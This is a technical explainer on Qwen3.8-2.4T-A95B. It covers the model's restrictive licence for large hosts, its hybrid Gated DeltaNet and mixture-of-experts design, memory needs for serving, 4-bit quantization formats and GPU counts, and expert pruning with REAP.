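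| Must large products show the model's name? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Alibaba's and Moonshot's approaches differ most on assistants, as that row of the table shows. Moonshot's definition of a model service excludes products that only embed the model in particular features or harnesses, so a company can build a coding assistant on K3 without owing Moonshot anything. Alibaba sells coding and office assistants itself, and its licences give it some control over large competitors' use of its models.

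Qwen hasn't explained why the smaller model has stricter terms, but one possible reason is that it is much easier to host. Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters and uses 6 billion of them at a time, according to *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026). Few small companies can afford the hardware for a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, so exempting them costs Alibaba little. Many more could offer Flash-Next cheaply and compete with Alibaba's own API.

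Users quickly noticed the change and, in the titles of two discussions on the model's page, asked why it isn't under Apache 2.0 and complained about the custom licence. In September, Qwen-Image-2.1, a model that generates and edits images, also lost the Apache 2.0 licence (Cornelißen (2026), in *Modell-News*).

Not all of Qwen's open models were under Apache 2.0 before August, however. *Qwen License Agreement 2024*, an entry in ScanCode LicenseDB's public catalog of software licences, shows that Alibaba used a custom licence for the large Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024. The catalog classifies that licence as "Proprietary Free". Forkast gives the impression that all the earlier models were under Apache 2.0 when it contrasts the new licence with those of "previous iterations".

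### Whether the licence is open source

Qwen3.8-Max is not open source by the usual standard. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the most widely used definition of open source, requires a licence to allow every field of use and to treat all persons and groups alike. A licence that makes large hosts ask for permission fails this test, even if it is free for everyone else. Publishing the missing training data and code wouldn't solve this problem.

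Alibaba can refuse a large host or set terms the host can't accept, which is a more serious problem than the price. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its ‘open’ AI model* suggests that charging these users blurs the line between open source and a commercial product, but people have always been allowed to sell open-source software.

Companies vary in how carefully they use the term "open source". Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source" in its own materials. Qwen uses the vaguer phrases "open release" and "open-model family" on the model card for the released weights. But Alibaba also promotes Qwen as the world's most-downloaded open-source model family, according to eWeek. Reuters called Qwen3.8-Max both open source and open weight.

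Some developers object even to the term "open weight". One commenter on K3's Hugging Face page argued that K3 wasn't open weight either, because large companies had to ask Moonshot before serving it, and called it "a licensable model essentially". This goes too far if the term just means that anyone can download the weights, but the restriction does matter in practice. Most people can't run a model this large themselves and depend on hosting companies, so restricting hosts also affects users who would never need a separate licence.

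The label can have legal consequences in the European Union, whose AI Act exempts the makers of models under free and open-source licences from some documentation duties. Constantin considers the licence of Flash-Next more important under the Act than its architecture. The licence probably matters less for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, because the exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. By a common estimate, training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 95 billion active parameters would exceed that threshold after about 18 trillion tokens. Alibaba hasn't said how many tokens it used for Qwen3.8, but it used about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025.

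### Whether model makers need the money

The main argument for these terms is that training is very expensive and giving away the weights brings in no direct revenue. The Next Web points out that Chinese labs are also in a price war, which limits what they can charge for their own APIs. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, notes that several hosting businesses sell access to other companies' open models as a core product, and that coding agents have greatly increased the number of tokens they can sell. Without a licence condition, the lab that paid for the training gets none of the hosting revenue.

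DigitalOcean's chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, told Reuters that hosts get help running the model efficiently and early access to the next version in return for their payments. He called the arrangement a "freemium" model. His company already has such an agreement, so he isn't a neutral judge. Dan Fu of Together AI, another hosting company, emphasized that hosts make their money by improving how the model runs. A lab that takes a share of their revenue therefore also takes part of the return on that work.

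It is also unclear how many companies the thresholds affect. The blog Interconnected called K3's $20 million limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. But 虎嗅网 reports that SiliconFlow, which it describes as China's largest independent seller of tokens, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025. These claims can both be true because large cloud companies count all their revenue, while SiliconFlow has only an AI business. Alibaba's higher limit lets specialized hosts earn more before they reach it but makes no difference to large cloud companies.

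eWeek makes a broader claim, that the free 27B model attracts developers and the Max licence then ensures that "any truly successful enterprise eventually pays a toll". This is an exaggeration. A retailer or a hospital could earn billions of dollars with the help of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and never need a separate licence, because it isn't in either of the two restricted businesses.

Other labs earn money without such restrictions. DeepSeek kept the MIT license for V4 Pro and raised its API prices at peak hours by 350 percent, according to 虎嗅网. Z.ai, which also uses the MIT license for GLM-5.3 Flash, raised its API prices by 83 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and usage still grew by 400 percent. These examples weaken the claim that labs have to charge hosts, though a lab can only raise prices like this if customers prefer its own API to cheaper hosts of the same weights. MiniMax has moved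 in the opposite direction from Alibaba. It banned all commercial use of its M2.7 model but set a $20 million threshold for M3.

By late August, the new terms showed little sign of bringing in much money. 虎嗅网 found no significant licensing revenue in any company's published accounts, and concluded that the licences had so far mainly given the labs a way to get large hosts to negotiate.

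## How the model's design sets its memory needs

A server that runs Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B needs memory for the model's weights and for a working record of every conversation in progress. The weights take up the same space no matter how many people use the model, but each additional user adds another record. The dimensions on the model card are enough to estimate both amounts.

### One token's path through the layers

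The software first looks up the token in a table with 248,320 rows and gets a list of 8,192 numbers, called the token's hidden state. This list passes through 92 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a few experts process the token by itself. Both steps add their results to the list instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the software uses another large table to turn the list into a score for every candidate next token.

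The layers form 23 identical groups of four. In each group, three layers use Gated DeltaNet and the fourth uses ordinary attention, which Qwen calls "Gated Attention" because a learned gate adjusts its output. This is the architecture of Qwen3.5 on a larger scale, and vLLM (2026) could run the new model without architectural changes. Other Qwen models from the same line are therefore a reasonable guide to details that the model card leaves out.

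Ordinary attention gives each token a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The model compares the new token's query with the key of every token so far. The better a key matches, the more weight its token's value gets in the result. The server stores the old keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The layer can use any earlier token individually, but the cache and the work per token grow as the text gets longer.

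### How the router picks experts

Each expert is a small network made of three matrices. Two of them reduce the hidden state from 8,192 numbers to 2,048, with one acting as a gate on the other, and the third expands the result back to 8,192. A router in each layer selects the experts. The card doesn't describe the steps, but *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture*, a diagram of a smaller model in the family, shows how it works there. With the numbers for the large model, the procedure is:

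1. The router multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix to get a score for each of the layer's 512 experts.
2. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. It keeps the ten highest weights and rescales them so that they add up to 1 again.
4. The ten selected experts process the hidden state, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.
5. A shared expert, which processes every token, adds its own output.

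The hidden state includes information from earlier tokens, so the same word can go to different experts in different sentences. Every layer has its own router and its own 512 experts. Across all layers, a token passes through 920 of the model's 47,104 routed experts.

### Counting the parameters

One expert has 3 × 8,192 × 2,048 parameters, or about 50.3 million. Multiplying by 512 experts and 92 layers gives 2.37 trillion, nearly the whole model. For the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the same formula gives 120.8 billion parameters in the routed experts, matching the number that *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculated from the configuration file.

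The number of heads and the size of each head determine the sizes of the attention matrices, which the card doesn't list directly. A head is one of several copies of the attention calculation that run in parallel in a layer. The estimates below assume that the gate on each attention output is as wide as the output.

| Part of the model | Total parameters (billions) | Used for one token (billions) |
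| --- | --- | --- |
| Routed experts | 2,370.8 | 46.3 |
| Shared experts | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 69 layers | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| Ordinary attention, 23 layers | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Routers | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Input and output tables | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sum, before rounding | 2,419.8 | 95.3 |

The 11 experts used in each layer account for about 51 billion active parameters, and the model's other active parameters bring that count to the 95 billion in its name. Attention makes up less than 2 percent of all parameters but about 42 percent of the active ones.

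The published files are slightly larger than this count implies. vLLM lists the 16-bit version at 4.45 TiB, enough for about 2.446 trillion parameters at two bytes each, or roughly 26 billion more than in the table. The difference is probably an extra layer that predicts several tokens ahead for speculative decoding. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that layer has 512 experts of its own, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. A similar layer in Qwen3.8-Max would have about 26 billion parameters, enough to account for the difference.

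### Why all the weights have to be in memory

The model uses only about 4 percent of its parameters for each token, but the server can't load just those 4 percent in advance. The router in layer 50, for example, chooses experts based on a hidden state that doesn't exist until layer 49 has finished, and the next token will probably need different experts. A machine could keep the experts on disk and fetch them when needed, but it might have to read up to 46 billion parameters for every token.

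A busy server also uses most of the experts almost all the time. If it processed 100 tokens from different users at once, and each token used ten of a layer's 512 experts at random, the tokens together would use about 86 percent of that layer's experts. Real routing is less even, but the server still can't leave out many experts without slowing some users down.

An operator of Qwen3.8-Max has to pay for enough memory to hold all 2.4 trillion parameters before serving any users, even though the model needs only roughly as much calculation as a conventional model with 95 billion parameters. NVIDIA's claim in its launch post that serving costs track the active parameters, not the full 2.4 trillion, is therefore right for calculation but wrong for memory.

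Qwen partly worked around this in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has an additional 51 billion parameters in tables indexed by short sequences of tokens. The server can keep these tables in ordinary memory instead of on the GPU (*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*). It can fetch the rows it needs ahead of time because they depend only on the text. It can't do this with experts, because their selection depends on the calculation itself.

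### A memory of fixed size

Gated DeltaNet replaces the growing list of keys and values with a grid of numbers, the state. Each new token changes the numbers in the grid, but the grid stays the same size. The rule for the change comes from Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

The symbols mean the following:

- Sₜ is the state after token number t, and Sₜ₋₁ is the state before it. In Qwen's model, each is a grid of 128 × 128 numbers.
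- kₜ and vₜ are the token's key and value, each a column of 128 numbers. The model scales the key to length 1.
- αₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state to keep.
- βₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to write the new value.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged.
- ᵀ turns a column into a row, so vₜkₜᵀ is a full 128 × 128 grid.

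The model computes αₜ and βₜ afresh for each token. To read from the state, it multiplies the state by the token's query, qₜ.

To apply the rule, the model first shrinks the whole state by multiplying it by αₜ. It then looks up the value that the shrunken state holds for the current key and moves that value toward vₜ by the fraction βₜ. Suppose the old value is 10, the new value is 20, αₜ is 0.9 and βₜ is 0.5. The old value shrinks to 9 and then moves halfway to 20, so the state now holds 14.5. If βₜ were 1, it would hold 20.

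Simpler versions of this idea only add new values to old ones. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a technical post about a similar design, gives the example of a text in which a man is in Beijing and later moves to Shanghai. A state that only adds values would return a blend of the two cities. The correction step lets the model replace the old city with the new one.

Yang and her colleagues combined this correction with the shrinking step in Gated DeltaNet because each had a weakness alone. DeltaNet uses only the correction and can't quickly clear out old material when the subject changes. Shrinking alone, as in Mamba2, weakens everything at once. The team trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether they could find a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens of essays. Gated DeltaNet succeeded 92.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.2 percent for Mamba2 and 18.6 percent for DeltaNet.

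With 8,000 tokens, however, Gated DeltaNet's success rate dropped to 29.6 percent. This may be partly because the models had trained on texts of only 4,000 tokens, but any state of fixed size has a limit. A 128 × 128 grid can keep at most 128 keys completely separate, and beyond that the stored values start to interfere with each other. Qwen's model has 128 of these grids in each of its 69 DeltaNet layers, which is a lot of space but not enough for an exact record of a very long text.

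This is a good reason to keep some ordinary attention. On a set of retrieval tasks, Yang and colleagues measured average scores of 30.6 for pure Gated DeltaNet, 37.0 for a model with only ordinary attention, and 39.0 and 40.1 for two mixed designs. These scores are only indirect evidence for Qwen's mix, because the test models were far smaller than Qwen's, the inputs were cut to 2,000 tokens, and the attention layers in the mixed designs covered only a window of recent text. Qwen's strong result on the long-context test MRCR v2 is more relevant because it comes from the finished model, though it doesn't show how much each kind of layer contributes.

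### Memory for one conversation

The KV cache covers only the 23 ordinary attention layers. Each stores a key and a value for each of four heads, with 256 numbers per key or value, so one token takes up 23 × 2 × 4 × 256 = 47,104 numbers. In FP8, at one byte per number, a conversation that fills the native context length of 262,144 tokens needs 12.3 GB of cache.

The DeltaNet state consists of 69 × 128 × 128 × 128 numbers, or about 145 million. At 32 bits each, they take up 552 MiB (0.58 GB), whether the conversation has ten tokens or a million. The DeltaNet layers also store short windows of recent inputs, which add little to the total.

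The last column of this table shows what the same conversation would need if all 92 layers used ordinary attention:

| Length in tokens | KV cache | DeltaNet state | Total | If all layers used ordinary attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 0.19 GB | 0.58 GB | 0.77 GB | 0.77 GB |
| 32,768 | 1.5 GB | 0.58 GB | 2.1 GB | 6.2 GB |
| 262,144 | 12.3 GB | 0.58 GB | 12.9 GB | 49.4 GB |
| 1,010,000 | 47.6 GB | 0.58 GB | 48.2 GB | 190.3 GB |

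The mixed design uses as much memory as ordinary attention at 4,096 tokens and more at shorter lengths. At the native context limit, it uses about a quarter as much. The reduction stays below a factor of four because a quarter of the layers still have a cache that grows with context length.

Compute and memory are bounded up to a million tokens only in the 69 DeltaNet layers. In the other 23, the cache and the computation for each new token grow in direct proportion to the length of the text. NVIDIA's post therefore goes too far when it describes both compute and memory as "bounded" up to that length.

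Sharing keys and values between query heads, an older technique, saves even more memory than the DeltaNet layers do. Each ordinary attention layer has 64 query heads, and each group of 16 shares one set of keys and values. If every query head had its own set, the cache would be 16 times larger, and a conversation at the native limit would need almost 200 GB, even with only 23 layers storing keys and values.

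### Why the state often limits the number of users

SGLang is an open-source serving program like vLLM. According to its deployment guide for the model, the DeltaNet state, not the KV cache, usually limits how many requests a server can handle at once. Although the cache is 21 times larger than the state at 262,144 tokens (see the table above), most conversations are much shorter, and SGLang keeps up to five copies of the state for each request.

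The copies make prefix caching possible, which lets a server reuse its work when a new request starts with the same text as an earlier one. This matters a lot for agents because they may send the whole conversation again at every step, as in the office-work test of Qwen3.8-Max. Without prefix caching, the server would have to process all of it each time.

Reusing a KV cache is simple because new tokens only add entries to the end. If two requests share their first 8,000 tokens, the server uses those 8,000 entries for both. But each token overwrites the DeltaNet state, so a server that has processed 10,000 tokens can't work backward to the state at 8,000, as PyTorch explains in a post on hybrid models. The server has to save copies of the state along the way. SGLang saves them at regular intervals and gives each request that reuses one a separate duplicate to modify (LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles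 Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8*).

The number of slots, each with room for one copy of the state, depends on the settings:

| Setting in SGLang | Slots per request | Memory at 32 bits | KV cache of the same size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix caching off | 1 | 0.58 GB | 12,288 tokens |
| Simple prefix caching | 3 | 1.7 GB | 36,864 tokens |
| Default for this model | 5 (4 in some layouts) | 2.9 GB | 61,440 tokens |

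With the default setting, the state takes more memory than the cache for any conversation under about 61,000 tokens. Operators can store the state in 16 bits instead, which halves both the state's memory use and this threshold. According to SGLang's documentation for an earlier Qwen model, 32-bit numbers give more accurate results, but SGLang's recipes for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use 16 bits.

The number of requests a server can handle at once also depends on how its memory is divided. When SGLang starts, it sets aside one pool for states and another for the KV cache, by default in a ratio of 0.9 to 1. Suppose a server has 100 GB left after loading the weights. The state pool gets about 47 GB, enough for 16 requests with five 32-bit slots each. The cache pool gets about 53 GB, which holds 1.1 million tokens, or nearly 70,000 per request. If the average conversation is only 10,000 tokens long,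 the server has to turn away a seventeenth request while most of the cache is empty. The operator can change the ratio to make room for more requests.

Abdelfattah Lab's *Rethinking Prefix Caching for Hybrid LLMs* shows the same imbalance in another hybrid setup, where the server had room for 740,752 tokens of KV cache but only 424 states.

In measurements by vLLM's developers, a server with the maximum length set to 262,144 tokens had room for 25 simultaneous requests. With a maximum of 9,240 tokens, the same memory was enough for 506. The length fell by a factor of 28, but the number of requests rose only by a factor of 20. The fixed state that comes with every request probably accounts for much of the shortfall.

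SGLang's heading is a good rule for a chat service or an agent with moderately long conversations, but not for a law firm that fills the context window with contracts. At 262,144 tokens, the KV cache takes over four times as much memory as even five 32-bit states and becomes the limit.

### How Kimi K3 compares

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a very similar layout, as 腾讯科技 pointed out when Qwen released its weights. These figures come from the two models' published dimensions:

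| | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers with a fixed-size state | 69 of 92 | 69 of 93 |
| Layers with a KV cache | 23 | 24 |
| Routed experts per layer | 512, of which 10 work on a token | 896, of which 16 work on a token |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 | 2 |
| Parameters in one routed expert | 50.3 million | 33.0 million |
| Share of parameters active | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Numbers in the KV cache per token | 47,104 | 13,824 |
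| State per request at 32 bits | 552 MiB | 414 MiB |

K3's first layer has one large network instead of experts. In the other layers, K3 halves the width of the hidden state before the routed experts process it, so these experts are smaller than Qwen's despite their larger inner dimension (SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*).

The fixed-size layers in K3 use Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet. In Qwen's version, a single αₜ shrinks a head's whole state by the same proportion. K3 has a separate αₜ for each of the state's 128 rows, so it can discard some of the stored information quickly and keep the rest. This doesn't change the size of a state. K3 needs less memory because it has 96 heads per layer, compared with 128 in Qwen's model.

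Each of K3's ordinary attention layers stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per token, from which the model can recover the keys and values for all its heads. One copy of K3's cache is therefore less than a third the size of Qwen's. This advantage can disappear when several GPUs share the work. SGLang puts K3's cache at about 27 KB per token on each GPU, which is the size of the lists from all those layers in 16-bit numbers, so every GPU in that setup holds a full copy. With Qwen, four GPUs can each hold one of the model's four key-value heads. Each GPU would then store 11,776 numbers per token, slightly fewer than the 13,824 for K3.

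Both companies have changed the ordinary attention layers in newer models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, has the same 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers, but its other 24 attend to at most 2,048 selected earlier tokens at a time (Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). Qwen made a similar change in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Selecting tokens this way reduces computation on long texts but doesn't by itself shrink the KV cache, because the model may select different tokens at the next step, so data for all the earlier ones must stay stored.

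## Number formats and how many GPUs each needs

Qwen's original files store each weight as a 16-bit number (BF16) and take up 4.45 TiB, or about 4,900 GB. Eight of Nvidia's large B300 GPUs, the usual number in one server, have less than half that much memory. Operators can fit the model on one server by storing most weights in 4 bits, a form of quantization.

### How 4-bit weights work

Four bits allow only 16 patterns. In both NVFP4 and MXFP4, these represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Most weights are much closer to zero than to 0.5, so rounding them directly would turn them into zero. The conversion software therefore splits the weights into small blocks and gives each block one scale factor. It divides every weight in the block by the scale factor and rounds the result to the nearest available value. To use a weight, the GPU multiplies the stored value by the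 scale factor.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.12. Dividing it by a scale of 0.02 gives 6, the top of the range. Another weight, 0.055, becomes 2.75, which rounds to 3, so the GPU reads it back as 0.06. A weight of 0.004 becomes 0.2, which rounds to 0.

NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 weights and stores each scale as an 8-bit floating-point number. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. In the example, MXFP4 might have to use a scale of 1/32 instead of 0.02, which would round 0.055 to 0.0625. With the scales included, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per weight and MXFP4 takes 4.25. FP8 has 256 patterns instead of 16, so it rounds less and one scale can cover many more weights.

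The Hugging Face user dudeman2512 measured the rounding error on a sample of this model's layers (*Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-FP8*). The average error was 2.6 percent of the size of the weights in FP8, 9.5 percent in NVFP4 and 11.2 percent in a 4-bit integer format. An error of nearly 10 percent is less serious than it sounds because the model adds up thousands of products to get each result, and many of the errors cancel out.

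Most of the 4-bit versions also round the activations, the intermediate results that the model multiplies by its weights. GPUs with 4-bit hardware get the full gain in speed only when both the weights and the activations are in 4 bits. Activations depend on the input text, so Inferact and NVIDIA ran sample texts through the model to find suitable scales, while AMD's version calculates them as it runs.

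### Who made each version

Qwen published the BF16 and FP8 files itself. Two companies tied to the main serving programs released NVFP4 versions at launch: Inferact, founded by vLLM developers, and RadixArk, where the SGLang team works (LMSYS). The American software company Red Hat made several more, including Red Hat AI's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4*, and NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026) followed on 27 August. Inferact, AMD (AMD's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-Quark-MXFP4*) and, according to SGLang, Qwen made MXFP4 versions for AMD's GPUs.

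| Format | Maker | What the maker converted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVFP4 | Inferact | Selected layers, including the routed experts |
| NVFP4 | Red Hat | Expert layers |
| NVFP4 and FP8 | Red Hat | Expert layers to NVFP4, attention to FP8 |
| NVFP4 | NVIDIA | Matrix multiplications inside the layers |
| MXFP4 | AMD | Routed experts |
| MXFP4 and FP8 | Qwen | Experts to MXFP4, attention and other dense parts to FP8 |

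The routed experts hold 98 percent of the parameters, so makers of quantized versions can leave everything else in 16 bits, which takes only about 100 GB. Inferact's NVFP4 version seems to do this, because files with the routed experts at 4.5 bits per weight and the rest at 16 should total 1.32 TiB, the size vLLM lists.

The same calculation for MXFP4 gives 1.25 TiB, but vLLM lists Inferact's version at 1.45 TiB. Inferact probably kept more of the model in a larger format, though it hasn't explained the difference.

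AMD made its version from Qwen's FP8 files, so its weights were rounded twice. AMD's conversion tool, Quark, processes one file at a time, so repeating the conversion doesn't require a machine that can hold the whole model.

### From file size to GPU count

vLLM's developers list how many GPUs each version needs:

| Format | Weights | Memory to plan for | B300 (268 GB) | MI355X (288 GB) | H200 (141 GB) | GB300 (trays of 4) |
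| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BF16 | 4.45 TiB | 5,871 GB | 24 | 24 | 48 | 24 |
| FP8 | 2.27 TiB | 2,996 GB | 16 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| MXFP4 | 1.45 TiB | 1,917 GB | – | 8 | 16 | – |
| NVFP4 | 1.32 TiB | 1,737 GB | 8 | – | 16 | 8 |
| NVFP4 with a quarter of the experts removed | 1.04 TiB | 1,373 GB | 8 | – | 16 | 8 |

The B300 and GB300 columns are for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The H200 is from the generation before, called Hopper, and the MI355X is AMD's.

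The FP8 row for the B300 works like this:

1. The weights take up 2.27 TiB, or 2,496 GB. Adding 20 percent for conversations and other working memory gives 2,996 GB.
2. At 268 GB per GPU, that is 11.2 GPUs, so the model needs at least 12.
3. In vLLM's standard layout, every GPU takes an equal share of the 64 attention heads. Only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 GPUs are allowed, so 12 becomes 16, or two servers.

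NVFP4 needs 1,737 GB, or 6.5 GPUs at 268 GB each. In practice that means one full server of eight GPUs, since seven is the minimum.

The FP8 version doesn't fit on one B300 server, even without the extra 20 percent. The server's eight 288 GB GPUs have 2.30 TB of memory in total, and SGLang's developers say the weights, which they put at about 2.4 TB, miss fitting "by a hair". The actual files are closer to 2.5 TB, so the shortfall is about 190 GB, or 8 percent of the server's memory. Even a server with just enough memory for the weights would have none left to handle users' requests.

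vLLM and SGLang give different memory sizes for the B300, but 268 GiB and 288 GB are the same amount. vLLM's table probably has the wrong unit for this GPU. Using 288 GB throughout wouldn't change any of the final GPU counts.

The FP8 version can run on fewer than 16 GPUs. On 13 August, vLLM's developers ran it on 12 GB300 GPUs by splitting the layers evenly across three trays. They treat this as a fallback because the standard layout is faster when the number of GPUs allows it.

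### Where vLLM and SGLang disagree

For BF16, vLLM lists 24 GPUs and SGLang uses 32. The weights and working memory need 22 B300s, and 24 is the next number that fills whole servers. But the model's 64 attention heads don't divide evenly among 24 GPUs, so an operator would have to split the model by layers as well. SGLang avoids this with 32 GPUs in eight GB300 trays. SGLang's developers haven't finished testing that setup, so neither number is well established.

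vLLM's sample command for BF16 uses only 16 GPUs, which contradicts its own table. Sixteen B300s or MI355Xs have about 4.6 TB of memory between them, less than the weights alone, so anyone who copies the command for those GPUs should expect it to fail.

vLLM also lists NVFP4 for 16 H200s, whereas SGLang describes the format as Blackwell-only and NVIDIA names only Blackwell as supported hardware. The H200 can't multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers directly. vLLM can, however, keep weights in 4 bits on older GPUs and convert them to a larger format just before each calculation. This saves memory but not computation. The H200 entries may also be simple capacity estimates, since the NVFP4 test run that vLLM documents was on GB300s. An H200 owner would be safer with FP8 on 32 GPUs, or should at least test NVFP4 before relying on it.

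SGLang's developers say the NVFP4 weights would fit on one server with eight B200s, Blackwell GPUs with less memory than the B300. But they use two servers, because one would leave only about 25 GB per GPU for everything else.

### Does the 4-bit model give worse answers?

vLLM's launch post includes a comparison of Inferact's NVFP4 version with FP8 on two math tests. NVFP4 scored slightly higher on both, but the differences are too small to mean much:

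- GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school problems. NVFP4 scored 90.37 percent and FP8 scored 89.61, a difference of ten problems. Chance alone typically moves a score like this by about 0.8 points.
- AIME25 has 30 competition problems, and Inferact ran each three times. NVFP4 averaged 92.22 percent and FP8 averaged 87.78, a difference of four attempts out of 90.

Rounding removes information, and there is no good reason to expect it to make a model better at math. These results rule out a large drop in scores, but not a loss of a point or two.

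AMD's tests have a similar problem, because easy problems with short answers give small errors little chance to build up. On GSM8K, AMD's MXFP4 version and Qwen's FP8 version both scored 97.49 percent in SGLang. In vLLM, MXFP4 scored about 95.6 percent and FP8 about 95.9 percent, each with a standard error of almost 0.6 points (AMD (2026)). The test setup made more difference than the number format. AMD ran the SGLang tests with reasoning off and answers limited to 2,048 tokens, although Qwen says reasoning should stay on.

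NVIDIA ran the broadest test of the full model, comparing its NVFP4 version with the BF16 original:

| Benchmark | BF16 | NVFP4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.55 | 92.58 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 41.43 | 40.55 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 54.44 | 56.21 |
| AA-LCR (long texts) | 71.50 | 71.63 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.93 | 81.73 |
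| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 76.03 | 76.40 |

This is fairly good evidence that NVFP4 loses little, because it covers long texts and agent tasks as well as short questions. The 4-bit version scored higher on five of the six tests, again probably by luck. It scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam, which has by far the most questions of the six, so a small real loss is possible. NVIDIA doesn't give the number of runs or any error margins, and it sells the GPUs that this format is made for.

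The BF16 model scored 76.03 on Terminal Bench, more than ten points below the 86.6 that Qwen reported for Qwen3.8-Max. The two companies probably used different harnesses and limits, so the gap doesn't show that the released weights are weaker than the hosted model.

The closest thing to an outside check of Inferact's version comes from a competitor, Red Hat AI. Its *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4-FP8* reports GPQA Diamond scores of 92.9 for both Inferact's version and Red Hat's own NVFP4 version, 93.1 for the mixed version, and 92.6 for the original. The test has 198 questions, so the largest gap, half a point, is about one question. The original's score matches the one on Qwen's model card, so Red Hat may have copied it instead of running the test again.

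Benchmark scores can miss changes in the text a model writes. *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4 AWQ AutoRound allfp4*, a 4-bit version of the smaller 27B model, chose the same next token as the original 93.1 percent of the time in its maker's test of about 143,000 points, compared with 96.2 percent for Qwen's FP8 version. Most of the differences are probably harmless, because the 4-bit model changed 37 percent of the choices that had been nearly tied but only 0.16 percent of those where the original overwhelmingly favored one token.

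There is less evidence for MXFP4, since AMD's published tests of it on the 2.4-trillion-parameter model use only GSM8K. AMD's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-MXFP4-AttnFP8-V2* gives results for an older, smaller Qwen model on six benchmarks, several of them averaged over eight or 16 runs. The MXFP4 version kept between 98.5 and 99.6 percent of the original score on each benchmark, and a drop on all six looks more like a real loss than chance. That version also has its attention layers in FP8, so AMD's version of the new model, which leaves those layers unchanged, might lose a little less.

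No independent evaluator appears to have compared the formats on Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. For most uses, the existing tests are enough to justify a 4-bit version. Anyone who depends on very long agent runs or texts close to a million tokens should run their own comparison. The smaller files made for workstations, with one to three bits per weight, carry more risk.

### Removing a quarter of the experts

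Red Hat also published a version called NVFP4-REAP-25, which combines 4-bit weights with the removal of a quarter of the routed experts. The method, Router-weighted Expert Activation Pruning, comes from Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*. It gives each expert j a score:

Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) × ‖fⱼ(x)‖

Here x is a token, gⱼ(x) is the weight the router gives to expert j, and ‖fⱼ(x)‖ is the size of that expert's output. The average covers only the tokens the router sent to that expert.

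To get the scores, an operator runs sample texts through the model and records these numbers every time the router picks an expert. The software then deletes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer. In Qwen's model, removing a quarter of the experts means deleting 128 of 512 in each layer. The router still chooses ten, now from the remaining 384, so the model needs less memory but about as much computation per token.

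Because the score averages only over the tokens that used an expert, an expert that contributes a lot to just 50 tokens will score higher than one that adds a little to 5,000. Deleting the least-used experts would remove the first expert before the second. In the team's tests, removing half of Qwen3-Coder-480B's experts that way cut its score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, from 54 percent to zero.

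Lasby and colleagues also argue against merging similar experts. Merging replaces them with a fixed blend, so the router can no longer favor one expert for some tokens and the other for the rest. REAP deletes experts instead, which leaves the router with separate control over each one that remains.

Their results for two large models, in percent, were good on coding but less so elsewhere:

| Model and test | Original | 25% removed | 50% removed |
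| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, SWE-bench Verified | 54.0 | 54.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, multiple-choice questions | 75.0 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K2, SWE-bench Verified | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Kimi K2, multiple-choice questions | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |
| Kimi K2, tool use | 66.6 | 63.5 | 56.4 |

When the team chose experts using samples of general web text instead of code, coding accuracy collapsed, and some of the compressed models stopped producing coherent output. The outcome also varies between models. vLLM's *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Compression with REAP Expert Pruning* reports that Qwen3-30B kept 98.9 percent of its math score after losing a quarter of its experts, but the smaller Moonlight-16B kept only 79.8 percent. vLLM's developers attribute the difference to Moonlight having fewer redundant experts.

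Red Hat doesn't appear to have published a quality test of its pruned Qwen3.8 model. The results for Qwen3-Coder-480B are encouraging because that model is large and from the same family, but they can't replace testing the pruned Qwen3.8 model itself.
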